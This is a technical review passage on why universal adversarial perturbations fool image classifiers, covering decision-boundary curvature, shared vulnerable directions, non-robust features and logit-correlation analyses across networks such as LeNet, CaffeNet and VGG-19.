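The theorem predicts that random vectors from such a subspace are universal perturbations, with no further optimisation. Such vectors fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of images, more than vectors from the subspace of normals did. A pattern from the 2016 algorithm had a similar fooling rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. In the space of CIFAR-10 images, random noise needs a length of roughly √3,072, or 55, times the distance to the boundary. The vectors were one fifth as long, or about 11 times that distance, and a sideways step of this length is enough to leave a disk whose radius is 61 times the distance to the boundary.

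A second test worked in reverse, starting from known universal perturbations and examining the shape of the boundary. For CaffeNet and LeNet, the researchers plotted cross-sections of the boundary in the plane of r(x) and a pattern produced by the 2016 algorithm. The boundary bent strongly around the image in these planes, but looked almost flat in cross-sections along random directions. The algorithm had found the curved directions just by searching for a vector that fools many images, since nothing in it favours curvature. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) state in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a later review with two of the same authors, that universal perturbations have most of their squared length in the subspace of shared, strongly curved directions.

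Strongly curved directions are rare. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured the curvature in every direction at the nearest boundary points of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, for LeNet and for NiN, a somewhat larger network. They used the formula

κ(z, v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F(z)‖),

where v is a direction along the boundary. In most of the principal directions, which are the mutually perpendicular directions of extreme curvature, the boundary was almost flat. The rest included both signs, with a bias towards negative curvature. On average, then, the boundary bends slightly away from natural images, and the positively curved subspace in the theorem has to be an exception to the general pattern. That is compatible with the theorem, which requires nothing of the other directions.

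Fawzi and colleagues also confirmed that images share the curved directions. They computed the principal directions for 100 training images and extracted those the images had most in common. Around unseen images, the LeNet boundary was far more curved along the leading shared directions than along random ones. Viewed as images, the leading directions were localised stripe patterns, similar to the edge detectors that vision networks often learn in their first layer. Noise confined to the first 200 shared directions changed LeNet's predictions much more often than equally strong noise perpendicular to them.

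### Why there are many patterns, and why they transfer

If almost any vector in the curved subspace works, different runs of an algorithm can easily produce different patterns. Two random vectors in a 300-dimensional subspace typically have a normalised inner product of around 0.06. This fits the five GoogLeNet patterns from 2016, whose inner products never exceeded 0.1. The CIFAR-10 patterns that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew from LeNet's curved subspace also had inner products below 0.1.

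If the curved subspaces of two networks overlap, a perturbation that fools one should also fool the other. The same paper compared the subspaces of LeNet and NiN by finding the most closely matching pair of directions, one from each subspace, then the next best pair perpendicular to the first, and so on. The angles between the two directions in the first few pairs were very small, unlike those for two random subspaces. For ImageNet, the paper plotted VGG-16's boundary along a fixed direction from CaffeNet's curved subspace, and the boundary bent around the image in most of the examples.

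Partial overlap would also explain why a pattern is weaker against a different network. But this explanation doesn't show why the boundaries of two separately trained networks curve in the same directions, since the geometry doesn't require it.

### Bend or tilt?

The theorem gives a sufficient condition for short universal perturbations, so a network could have them without any shared curvature. Finding curved directions in a vulnerable network also does not establish that the curvature made it vulnerable. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that how easily a perturbation can change an image's classification depends on the image's distance from the boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. They add that curved and vulnerable directions seem to be correlated in neural networks.

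If the boundary is flat but slightly tilted, so that its unit normal has a component c along v, a step along v crosses it at 1/c times the distance to the boundary. A component of 1/3 gives a step of 3, the same as a disk of radius 5. For CaffeNet, whose pattern is 15 to 40 times as long as the typical distance to the boundary, a component between 0.025 and 0.067 would be enough. That is ten to twenty-five times what one would expect by chance, but still a tiny tilt. If the boundary normals near most images had this component, with the same sign, v would be a universal perturbation even if the normals had almost nothing else in common.

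The normals to the decision boundary also lean towards the curved subspace. Fawzi and colleagues found that LeNet's per-image perturbations, r(x), had a projection onto the 200 shared directions of 0.64 times their full length, compared with 0.25 for random vectors. A random unit vector in this subspace therefore has a typical component along r(x) of 0.64/√200, or about 0.045, compared with about 0.018 for one in the whole space. By this estimate, alignment with the normals would let a vector from the subspace be about 2.5 times shorter than random noise with the same effect, but the vectors in the LeNet experiment were five times shorter. The comparison is rough because the two studies constructed their subspaces differently, but it suggests that alignment explains a substantial part of the effect and leaves some for curvature to explain.

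The two properties are also hard to separate in principle. Where a boundary curves in some direction, its normal tilts towards or away from that direction as one moves along it, so normals or gradients collected from different images will tend to reveal the curved directions as well.

Moving an image both ways along a direction v can distinguish flat boundaries from curved ones. In a linear classifier, if adding v raises a class's logit relative to its rivals, subtracting v lowers it. If the boundary bends around the image, both steps can raise it. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, tested four combinations of network and dataset. For each class, they computed the direction in which the boundary with that class bends most strongly around images of other classes, then moved images along it. Unlike in a linear classifier, the class's logit rose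 in both directions, and it eventually overtook the others for much of the dataset.

However, Jetley and colleagues chose these directions for their curvature, so the experiment does not show how much curvature contributes to the effect of an optimised universal perturbation. The cross-sections for CaffeNet and LeNet suggest that it contributes a good deal, but they show only individual images. A more systematic test would measure the fooling rates of an optimised perturbation and its negative, and record which classes the images end up in.

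### Curvature over what distance?

Many image classifiers are made of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces joined at creases. The network's Hessian is zero except at the creases, where it does not exist, so curvature at a single point is not a meaningful measure of how the boundary bends.

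According to Paiton and colleagues, Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors dealt with this by finite differences, dividing the change in gradient between two points a small distance h apart by h. The result is zero if both points lie on the same flat piece. If many creases lie between them, it is the average bend over that distance, so the estimated curvature depends on h. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reply that a smooth function approximates a ReLU network well on a scale somewhat larger than the flat pieces. This is a reasonable answer, because a universal perturbation is many times longer than the distance to the boundary and the fine structure of the creases should matter little to it.

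But the same fact creates a harder problem, because the theorem needs the bend to persist over the whole length of the perturbation, which is about 11 times the distance to the boundary for LeNet and 15 to 40 times for CaffeNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe their assumption as more "global" than curvature at a point. Jetley and colleagues make their predictions conditional on the quadratic approximation holding over a wide enough range and for enough images, which the Hessian near z cannot guarantee.

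Some evidence suggests that average curvature can change over such distances. Fawzi and colleagues used the sign of the average curvature to detect perturbations made for individual images. This works because, on average, the boundary bends away from natural images but around images that have just crossed it. On GoogLeNet, the method was more than 95% accurate at its best setting. It became less reliable when they made the perturbations up to five times as long, which they attribute to the method's dependence on local geometry. The experiment averaged curvature over all directions, and the few directions that images share may behave differently. The 85% fooling rate itself, together with the cross-sections, is the best evidence that the bend persists in those shared directions.

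Dohmatob and colleagues object that the curvature conditions are hard to verify because they refer to the exact boundary point nearest to each image. DeepFool and similar methods find that point only approximately. They also object that the earlier theory guarantees universal perturbations only in a subspace aligned with the network's gradients. This second objection applies to the flat-boundary theorem but not to the curvature theorem, which places no condition on the boundary's normals.

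Their theory treats the classifier as nearly linear around each image, and they report that the gradients of trained ReLU networks are almost constant there. This can be consistent with the curvature account, because a boundary can be flat enough for a linear approximation to look accurate and still bend enough for a universal perturbation to cross it. Over a sideways step just long enough to leave the disk, the normal to a circular boundary turns by about √(2/R) radians, where R is the circle's radius divided by the image's distance to the boundary. For CaffeNet, R is between about 110 and 800, so the normal turns by only 3 to 8 degrees.

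### Disputed formulas and newer networks

Paiton and colleagues (2026) also dispute how earlier researchers calculated curvature. They tested the formulas on spheres, whose curvature is one divided by the radius. For a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, the true value is 0.1, but the formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis was off by an average of about 150,000. The formula is supposed to remove the normal direction from the Hessian by multiplying the Hessian on both sides by I − ggᵀ, where g is the gradient. This works only if g has length 1, and the thesis does not rescale g to that length.

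Another group's similar formula, which uses a rescaled gradient, was wrong by an average of only 0.01. Including an extra curvature of zero for the normal direction among the ten produces exactly this error, so the rescaled formula is correct for every direction along the boundary.

The 2017 theorem paper describes the operation as a projection onto the boundary's tangent, which implies rescaling. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier studies may have computed the right values. If those studies did not rescale, long gradients could have mixed the normals into the supposedly curved directions. That mixing would not explain the high fooling rate, though, because the subspace of normals did worse in the same experiment.

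To avoid the problem of creases, Paiton and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a smooth alternative to ReLU. They examined a ResNet-50 on 50 test images, with ten boundary points per image, and repeated the analysis for the larger WideResNet-70 on ten images. Every boundary point had both positively and negatively curved directions. The boundary was much more curved within each image's own most vulnerable subspace than within random ones, but in networks with ordinary training, the mean curvature in these vulnerable subspaces tended to be negative. A direction therefore does not always need positive curvature to be dangerous to a particular image. These measurements do not establish whether the directions shared by many images are positively curved.

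Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, estimated curvature for larger images without derivatives. The method runs an attack that uses only predicted labels to move step by step along the boundary between a photograph and an image of another class, and it fits circles to the boundary along the way. At every distance from the photograph, an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a more curved boundary than three versions trained to resist adversarial perturbations. Across those distances, the average logarithm of the curvature ranged from 3.2 to 3.4 for the ordinary network and from 0.2 to 2.4 for the other three.

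These figures provide little evidence about the bend that the theorem requires. Sun expresses curvature relative to the distance between the photograph and the boundary point, and in these units the ordinary network's values correspond to about 25 to 31. Positive curvature at an image's nearest boundary point cannot exceed 1, because otherwise another part of the boundary would be closer to the image. Sun's measurements come from points much further away, and the estimates have no sign, so they do not show whether the boundary bends around the photograph or away from it.

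Both studies found flatter boundaries in more robust networks. This correlation does not show that flatness causes robustness, because training for robustness also moves the boundary further from the images, which would make the networks harder to fool whatever the boundary's shape. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that penalising curvature during training makes networks about as robust as adversarial training does. This supports a causal role for curvature, but does not separate the effect of the boundary's shape from that of its distance either. Neither Sun nor Paiton and colleagues tested whether different images share the curved directions, so the direct evidence that they do comes from LeNet, NiN, CaffeNet and VGG-16.

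## Are the vulnerable directions the ones the classifier uses to recognise classes?

The shape of the boundary does not explain why separately trained networks should be vulnerable in similar directions. Jetley and colleagues proposed in 2018 that networks use these directions to tell classes apart. If so, networks trained on the same photographs would be likely to share some of them. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists the proposal among the geometric explanations because it starts from curvature, but the proposal's conclusion is about features. There is good evidence that classifiers rely on their most vulnerable directions, but much weaker evidence that removing the vulnerability must reduce accuracy.

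### One class against the rest

A classifier with 100 classes has 4,950 boundaries between pairs of classes. Jetley and colleagues instead used one boundary per class, which separates that class from all the others. For each class, they used DeepFool to push images of the other classes to this boundary. They then averaged the Hessians at the points reached and took the eigenvectors of the average, much as in the earlier search for LeNet's shared curved directions.

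If an eigenvector has a large positive eigenvalue, the boundary bends around images of other classes in that direction, and a long enough step either way should move those images into class c. If the eigenvalue is strongly negative, the boundary bends around the images of c, and a step should move them out of the class. If the eigenvalue is near zero, the boundary is flat in that direction, and a step should have no effect.

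The procedure skips the step that removes the boundary normal from the Hessian, so the resulting directions can have a component along the normal, and "curved" describes them only approximately.

### Moving an image along one direction

To test these predictions, Jetley and colleagues moved images a distance s along a direction d of length 1 and plotted the logit of class c at each point. They used LeNet on MNIST (a dataset of handwritten digits), NiN and AlexNet on CIFAR-10, and a VGG network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

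All three predictions held. Larger steps either way along the most positively curved direction led the network to classify more of the other images as c. Along the most negatively curved direction, the logits of other classes overtook that of c, and the network stopped classifying images of c as c. Steps along flat directions changed neither the logit of c nor those of other classes over a wide range of distances. One of NiN's positively curved directions for the class "frog" looks like faint diamond-shaped stripes, and when these stripes were added to an image of a deer, the network classified it as a frog.

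The plots show these steps up to a distance of 1,000 for the CIFAR networks and 5,000 for MNIST. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, the typical change per value at those distances is about 18 on CIFAR and 180 on MNIST, so people would easily notice the largest perturbations.

The curves were often roughly symmetrical, so that subtracting a pattern had much the same effect as adding it. Jetley and colleagues suggest that a network trained on natural images learns to ignore the sign of a contrast. For example, a black bird and a white bird have opposite contrasts against a blue sky, but both should be classified as birds. They note that the symmetry may not hold for MNIST, where the contrast always has the same sign.

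### Why the same step works on different images

The curves for different images also had nearly the same shape. They were shifted up or down, but the logit of c responded to a step along d in much the same way whatever else was in the image. Jetley and colleagues describe this as approximate additive separability. Let F_c(x) be the logit of class c for image x, let a = x·d be the component of x along d, and let y be the rest of the image, perpendicular to d. Then

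F_c(x) ≈ G(a) + U(y)

for some functions G and U. A step of length s along d changes a and leaves y alone, so

F_c(x + sd) − F_c(x) ≈ G(a + s) − G(a).

The change in the logit of c depends on a but not on the rest of the image. If a is similar for most images, the same step raises the logit of c by a similar amount for all of them. The classifier changes an image's label to c when this increase, minus any increase in the logit of the image's current class, exceeds the original gap between the two logits. A single step long enough to close the gap for most images is a universal perturbation.

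Separability holds exactly for a linear classifier, where G is a straight line. It also does for a quadratic score if d is an eigenvector of its Hessian, because the terms that would mix a with y then vanish. In that case G can be a U-shaped curve such as ½λa², and the gain from a step is λ(as + s²/2). This gain is positive for any s larger than 2|a| and approaches ½λs² as s grows, so a single vector works on images on either side of the bottom of the curve.

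The argument is simplest if natural images have small components along d, and Fawzi and colleagues found signs of this. They projected the difference between two random CIFAR-10 images onto LeNet's 200 shared curved directions. The projection was only 0.10 times as long as the full difference, well below the ratio for random noise. Two images therefore typically differ along any one of these directions by about 0.7% of the distance between them. A perturbation 4% as long as that distance, pointed along one such direction, would be more than five times the typical difference. So a perturbation can be small compared with the whole image and still be far outside the natural range along that direction.

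Jetley and colleagues infer separability from looking at the curves and do not measure how closely the formula fits them. They also observed it along directions they had selected by averaging over many images, which favours directions with consistent effects.

### Recognising images from a few directions

The network must respond to the vulnerable directions, since perturbations along them change its predictions, but those responses might be useless for recognising natural images. Jetley and colleagues therefore tested how well the networks performed on images reduced to their components along only some directions.

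For each class, they selected the n most curved directions, then combined the selections for all classes into one subspace. They replaced every image x with its projection QQᵀx onto this subspace, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span it. With ten classes and n = 10, the projection keeps at most 100 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 dimensions.

In many cases, a network kept most of its accuracy with only a fairly small number of curved directions, while an equal number of the flattest directions gave far lower accuracy. Positively and negatively curved directions did about equally well. With only the most curved directions, accuracy was almost identical on training and unseen test images, and a gap opened only as less curved directions were added. What the networks learned about the vulnerable directions therefore also holds for new images, so these directions are not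 a product of overfitting.

The researchers then measured what share of the length of various perturbations lay in the same subspaces, including perturbations from DeepFool, perturbations from a faster per-image attack called FGSM, and universal perturbations. In general, the more useful a subspace was for classification, the larger the share it contained. Fawzi and colleagues found that in NiN, the 200 shared curved directions contained 60% of the length of per-image perturbations, nearly as much as in LeNet.

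A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Jetley and colleagues pointed out that linear classifiers behave the same way. A two-class linear classifier separates the classes along its weight vector, which is also the direction of the smallest successful perturbation. Some of this overlap should therefore be expected in any classifier. The experiments also show that in deep networks the directions are relatively few, that many images share them, and that they support accurate predictions on unseen images.

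### The same directions without curvature

Jetley and colleagues obtained equivalent directions without using curvature, by taking the singular vectors of DeepFool perturbations for many images, as the studies of boundary normals did. They then repeated the projection test. Accuracy rose quickly when they added directions from the largest singular value down and slowly when they started from the smallest, much as it had when they ordered directions by curvature.

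This simpler method also let them study AlexNet on ImageNet, although memory limits forced them to shrink the perturbations to 100 by 100 or 120 by 120 pixels. Accuracy levelled off at 49.37% and 51.31% respectively, matching the network's accuracy on images shrunk to the same sizes, so the singular vectors had captured everything the network could use in the smaller images.

The U-shaped curve shows why the two methods agree. The slope of ½λa² is λa, so a strongly curved direction also has a steep slope everywhere except near the bottom of the curve. In Jetley and colleagues' plots, directions with high curvature near the starting image also had steep slopes over a fairly large interval. The projection test therefore cannot separate the effect of a direction's curvature from the effect of its slope, which weakens the case for curvature as a separate cause.

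It does not remove the case altogether. A slope alone cannot explain why adding and subtracting the same pattern both raise the same logit. The test also measures accuracy on natural images rather than the fooling rate of a universal perturbation. On fooling rate, LeNet's curved subspace did better than its subspace of boundary normals.

In another experiment, Jetley and colleagues restricted DeepFool to a chosen subspace. It needed long perturbations unless the subspace contained directions that the network used for classification. They also report that it needed the shortest ones in subspaces where people could recognise the projected images. This is partly to be expected, because adding directions to a subspace can only make the projected image more complete and the shortest attack shorter. Still, the result suggests that the vulnerable subspaces contain the visible object, and that the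 problem is how strongly the network responds to small changes there.

### Must robustness cost accuracy?

From these results, Jetley and colleagues conclude that any defence that suppresses the vulnerable directions must also reduce accuracy, and that the network will remain vulnerable along whichever directions it still uses. They tested both claims by shrinking images, which discards fine detail, and enlarging them to the original 227 by 227 pixels before AlexNet classified them. The table gives the results for 2,000 ImageNet test images. The fooling rates are for DeepFool perturbations computed on the network without this resizing, at their original length and at two and ten times that length.

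| Size after shrinking | Accuracy | Fooling rate, original length | Fooling rate, 2× length | Fooling rate, 10× length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (unchanged) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 95.65% |
| 120 | 51.75% | 36.15% | 49.80% | 92.90% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 88.30% |

Shrinking images to size 200 cuts the fooling rate by two thirds and accuracy by only two points, but this protection is mostly illusory. DeepFool stops just past the class boundary, and shrinking the image reduces the perturbation's average length from 64 to 53, which leaves many images short of the boundary. Making the perturbation ten times as long restores the fooling rate to 97.65%, and its length is still only about 2% of the image's. Jetley and colleagues also computed new perturbations in the space of the shrunken images,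 and these were as effective as the originals had been on the unmodified network.

The experiment thus supports their claim that the network remains vulnerable along the directions it still uses. It is much weaker evidence about how much accuracy a network would lose by becoming robust, because this network never became robust. AlexNet's accuracy fell by up to ten points, but some of that loss may have occurred because it had not been trained on images without fine detail.

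A network can rely on features that the task doesn't require. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) removed the high spatial frequencies, which encode fine detail, from CIFAR-10 images. A DenseNet-121 trained on the original images classified 27.45% of the filtered ones correctly. The same architecture trained on filtered images reached 89.67% on the original test set, about three points below ordinary training, and was almost insensitive to high-frequency changes. A projection test on the first network would show that it relied on high frequencies, but not that another network could do the task nearly as well without them.

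The experiment shows that one can remove a large set of vulnerable directions with little loss of accuracy if the network has a chance to learn other features. It doesn't show the same for full robustness, because the retrained network still had nearby boundaries in the low frequencies. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, also give reason to doubt a strict trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In their main theoretical model, robust training can reduce accuracy. But they describe a similar setting in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although standard training finds an accurate one that is not robust.

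### Do other experiments support the link?

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also tested the link between small distances and useful features on artificial data, where they knew which direction separated the classes. One of the 100 dimensions determined the class, and the other 99 were noise. In the trained network, the median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the useful direction, 12.4 when a perturbation could use any combination of the other 99, and 102 when it was limited to a random three-dimensional subspace of those 99.

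They then swapped the low and high frequencies of ImageNet images and trained a new network on them. The directions with nearby boundaries largely swapped too. This is stronger causal evidence than the projection test, because the researchers changed the features and then saw the boundaries change.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether perturbations contain enough class information to train a classifier. They perturbed each training image so that a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by chance. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the chosen classes. Ilyas and colleagues call these non-robust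 features, meaning patterns that help predict the correct class but that a small perturbation can alter so that they indicate a wrong class.

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) repeated this experiment on a ten-class version of ImageNet, using targeted universal perturbations instead of per-image ones. The new network reached 23.2% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for per-image perturbations. Chance is about 10%, so universal perturbations contain some class information, but much less of it is useful for recognising new images. A universal perturbation might repeat a narrow set of cues that work on many images, whereas per-image perturbations together cover a wider range of features. Its directions would then be only a small part of what the classifier uses to recognise a class.

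Some perturbations may not use class features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) compares each perturbation's effect on the attacked network with its effect on four copies trained from different random starting points. If a perturbation barely affects the copies, it probably exploits a quirk of the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of successful per-image perturbations were of this kind when the size limit was small, but most used class features when it was larger.

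They also built perturbations designed not to affect the copies. Ordinary changes such as small rotations and shifts returned 86% of those images to their original class, whereas images perturbed by a standard attack kept their target class 95% of the time. Quirks of a single trained network like these probably explain only part of the universal effect. The patterns from 2016 transferred partly to networks of quite different design, which would be surprising if they relied only on such quirks.

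### Features that look meaningless

The directions that Jetley and colleagues found look like stripes and other simple textures, with no obvious connection to frogs or any other class. They take this as a sign that the networks represent classes much more crudely than people had assumed. A frog score that rises with the amount of diamond striping can help classify natural photographs and still be easy to exploit.

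Their networks were small or old even in 2018, and they computed curvature only for small images. Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dominant Patterns*, found comparable behaviour in larger ImageNet networks, including ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121. They optimised patterns to control a network's output when added to any image. These patterns look like regular textures, but the networks assigned each one to a class with more than 93% confidence. Adding the pattern to the test images moved about three quarters or more of them into that class.

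Some universal perturbations look meaningless, but others contain recognisable shapes. When Park and colleagues magnified their targeted perturbations, they could see birds and the heads of cats and dogs, and the patches that looked most like the target class were also the most effective. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a way to reconcile these observations. It presents evidence that non-robust features respond to patterns entangled with those that robust features respond to, so a pattern that looks like noise on its own may be a fragment of something recognisable.

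*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes the noise to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can raise a class's score by activating many unrelated features that overlap with it, and the perturbation need not resemble the class. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 internal dimensions, which makes some overlap unavoidable. On natural images, few features are active at once and the interference stays small, but an attacker can combine features in ways that natural images never do.

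On this account, a vulnerable direction could consist of features that are each useful for some class, but not for the class the perturbation produces. The projection test cannot rule this out, because it pools the directions for all classes and measures overall accuracy. A more precise test would keep or remove the directions found for one class at a time and check whether the network's ability to recognise that class changes.

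## Does the perturbation act as the feature and the image as the noise?

To a person, a universal perturbation looks like faint noise on top of a photograph. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, propose that for the network, the perturbation carries the features that decide the class and the photograph acts as noise. Their measurements fit this description well for targeted perturbations and less well for untargeted ones. The claim that photographs act as noise needs qualifying, because perturbations trained on actual noise instead of photographs are much weaker.

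Jetley and colleagues had reached a similar view by studying the shape of the classifier's decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the perturbation as an input in its own right.

### Measuring which part decides

The method compares the network's logits for three inputs: the image a, the perturbation b, and their sum c = a + b. Call the three lists of logits L_a, L_b and L_c. The Pearson correlation between two such lists X and Y is

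r(X, Y) = Σ(Xₖ − X̄)(Yₖ − Ȳ) / √(Σ(Xₖ − X̄)² · Σ(Yₖ − Ȳ)²),

where the sums run over the classes, and X̄ and Ȳ are the two lists' means. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that there is no linear relation. Zhang and colleagues regard b as dominant if L_c correlates more strongly with L_b than with L_a.

Here is an invented example with five classes.

| Input | Lorikeet | Macaw | Sea lion | Zebra | Jeep |
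|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Universal perturbation alone | 1 | 0 | 9 | 2 | −2 |
| Image + universal perturbation | 2 | 1 | 12 | 3 | −3 |
| Per-image perturbation alone | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Image + per-image perturbation | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The universal perturbation's logits have a mean of 2 and deviate from it by −1, −2, 7, 0 and −4. When the perturbation is added to the image, the logits have a mean of 3 and deviate from it by −1, −2, 9, 0 and −6. Multiplying the two sets of deviations class by class and summing the products gives 92, and dividing by √(70 × 122) gives a correlation of 0.996. The same calculation with the image's own logits in place of the perturbation's gives −6/√(50 × 122), or −0.08, so almost nothing of the image's logits is left.

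The per-image perturbation also changes the prediction, from lorikeet to macaw. But the perturbed image's logits still have a correlation of 0.73 with the original image's logits and exactly 0 with the perturbation's. The top class can change even if most of the logits stay the same.

To check the measure, Zhang and colleagues added together 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and classified the sums with VGG-19. In 445 pairs, the sum received the class of one of its two parts, and that part had the larger correlation 96% of the time. The larger correlation averaged 0.74 in these pairs and the smaller one 0.27. In the other 555 pairs, the sum received a third class, and the averages were closer, at 0.63 and 0.33. The measure is therefore reliable at identifying which part determines the class when one of them does. The check provides less evidence about cases where the two parts together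 produce a class that neither produces alone, which probably include many per-image perturbations.

### What the correlations show

In their supplementary material, Zhang and colleagues give the correlations for one image on each of three networks. The first number in each cell of the table is the correlation of the result with the image's logits, and the second is its correlation with the logits of whatever was added.

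| Added to the image | VGG-19, lorikeet | ResNet-152, space shuttle | AlexNet, water tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.97 / 0.21 | 0.97 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.56 |
| Targeted universal perturbation | 0.06 / 0.95 | −0.12 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.89 |
| Untargeted universal perturbation | 0.14 / 0.84 | −0.04 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.62 |
| Targeted per-image perturbation | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.37 |
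| Untargeted per-image perturbation | 0.95 / −0.01 | 0.94 / −0.11 | 0.98 / 0.06 |

In the first two rows, Gaussian noise barely changes the photograph's logits, and the photograph has about as little influence on the logits when combined with a targeted universal perturbation. The claim that images behave like noise is based on this similarity.

With untargeted perturbations, the photograph's logits contribute almost as little to the result, but the perturbation's logits also account for less of it. If L_a and L_b are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with L_c add up to the share of the variation in L_c that a weighted sum of L_a and L_b can reproduce. For VGG-19, that share is about 91% with the targeted universal perturbation, 73% with the untargeted one and 45% with the targeted per-image one. The rest comes from interaction between image and perturbation inside the network.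 With the untargeted perturbation, the winning classes also had probabilities of only 6% to 16%, so this case is better described as the networks losing the image than as their recognising the perturbation.

Zhang and colleagues assume that L_a and L_b are always nearly uncorrelated, because the two inputs are independent. The AlexNet column contradicts this. The squared correlations for Gaussian noise add up to 1.16, which is impossible for uncorrelated parts, so this network's logits for the photograph and the noise must be correlated. AlexNet's 0.62 for the untargeted perturbation is less impressive than it looks, since plain noise reached 0.56.

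The logits of a per-image perturbation alone barely correlate with those of the perturbed image, especially when the attack is untargeted. Zhang and colleagues infer that such a perturbation forms features only in combination with its image. This is plausible, but two things about the examples exaggerate the contrast with universal perturbations. The untargeted attacks moved each image to a similar class (lorikeet to macaw, space shuttle to airliner, water tower to beacon), so most logits hardly had to change. And the targeted per-image attacks gave the target class a probability of only 7% to 12%, while the targeted universal ones gave it nearly 100%. If a per-image attack continued until the network was just as confident, the perturbed image's logits might resemble the original image's much less.

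The per-image result is compatible with the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a new network learned real classes from per-image perturbations, although the two seem to conflict. A class signal too weak to show in a single perturbation's logits can add up over thousands of training examples, and the new network saw each perturbation on the image it was made for. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) present their claim as an extension of the Ilyas result in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features*, a short workshop version of their work, although they find that per-image perturbations behave like noise when isolated.

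### Is this more than a restatement of success?

Giving a network the perturbation alone is the same as adding it to a blank image. A pattern that makes the network classify nearly every photograph as a sea lion will probably do the same with a blank image, in which case L_b and L_c both peak at "sea lion". A per-image perturbation only has to work on one photograph, so it will probably fail on a blank image. The correlations therefore partly follow from the definitions of "universal" and "per-image".

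A correlation of 0.95 requires more than a shared peak. If two lists of 1,000 logits are unrelated, except that the same class stands h standard deviations above the rest in both, their correlation is about h²/(1,000 + h²). This is only 0.09 for h = 10 and reaches 0.95 only at h ≈ 138. The perturbation must therefore also determine much of the pattern among the other 999 classes, which the attack did not require.

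Zhang and colleagues found that VGG-19 still classifies one photograph of a pineapple correctly, with more than 99.9% probability, after they add either a targeted or an untargeted universal perturbation. The correlation between the network's outputs for the perturbed and clean photographs is 0.85 in the targeted case and 0.96 in the untargeted one. When they added a photograph of a jeep instead, VGG-19 still classified the combined image as a pineapple. The researchers suggest that some photographs have more dominant features than others, and that those with the most dominant features keep their classification. Confidence on the clean image does not explain the difference, because VGG-19 was also 100% confident about the lorikeet, which it misread once the perturbation was added. One could test the suggestion by checking whether photographs that dominate other photographs also tend to resist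 universal perturbations, but the evidence so far comes from a single photograph.

The correlations in the table also come from single images. A follow-up by Zhang, Benz and two other researchers, *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* (2021), averages the logits over all perturbed images. For untargeted perturbations, these averages are roughly proportional to the logits for the perturbation alone. The fooling rate also rises during training along with the perturbation's dominance. But averaging over many images removes most of what is specific to each one, so the averages would look dominated by the perturbation even if each image still affected its own logits.

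### Inside the network

If the perturbation carries features, its effect should be visible before the logits. The last-layer features are the list of values from which a network computes its logits. In *FG-UAP*, Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022) optimised a perturbation to turn these features as far as possible from their direction for the clean image, without specifying a class. With the perturbation added, the features of different photographs gathered around a new direction. Perturbations optimised this way had fooling rates between 91.5% and 98.5% on six convolutional networks.

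Ye and colleagues attribute this to neural collapse, the tendency of well-trained networks to give images of the same class nearly identical last-layer features. Because these features vary so little within a class, a perturbation that fools a few of its images should fool the rest. In support, they trained perturbations on one photograph per class instead of fifty and lost less than one percentage point on each network.

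However, similarity within a class does not explain how a universal perturbation fools images from different classes. In the same paper, a VGG-16 perturbation computed from only 32 photographs still fooled 97.2% of the validation images, compared with 98.5% for the full set. Those photographs can cover at most 32 of the 1,000 classes. Ye and colleagues also used rotated and mirrored copies of them, but these add no new classes. Whatever makes the photographs interchangeable must therefore extend across classes.

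A study from 2025 follows the effect from layer to layer. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, turned each layer's activations into probabilities p₁, p₂, … and computed their entropy,

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

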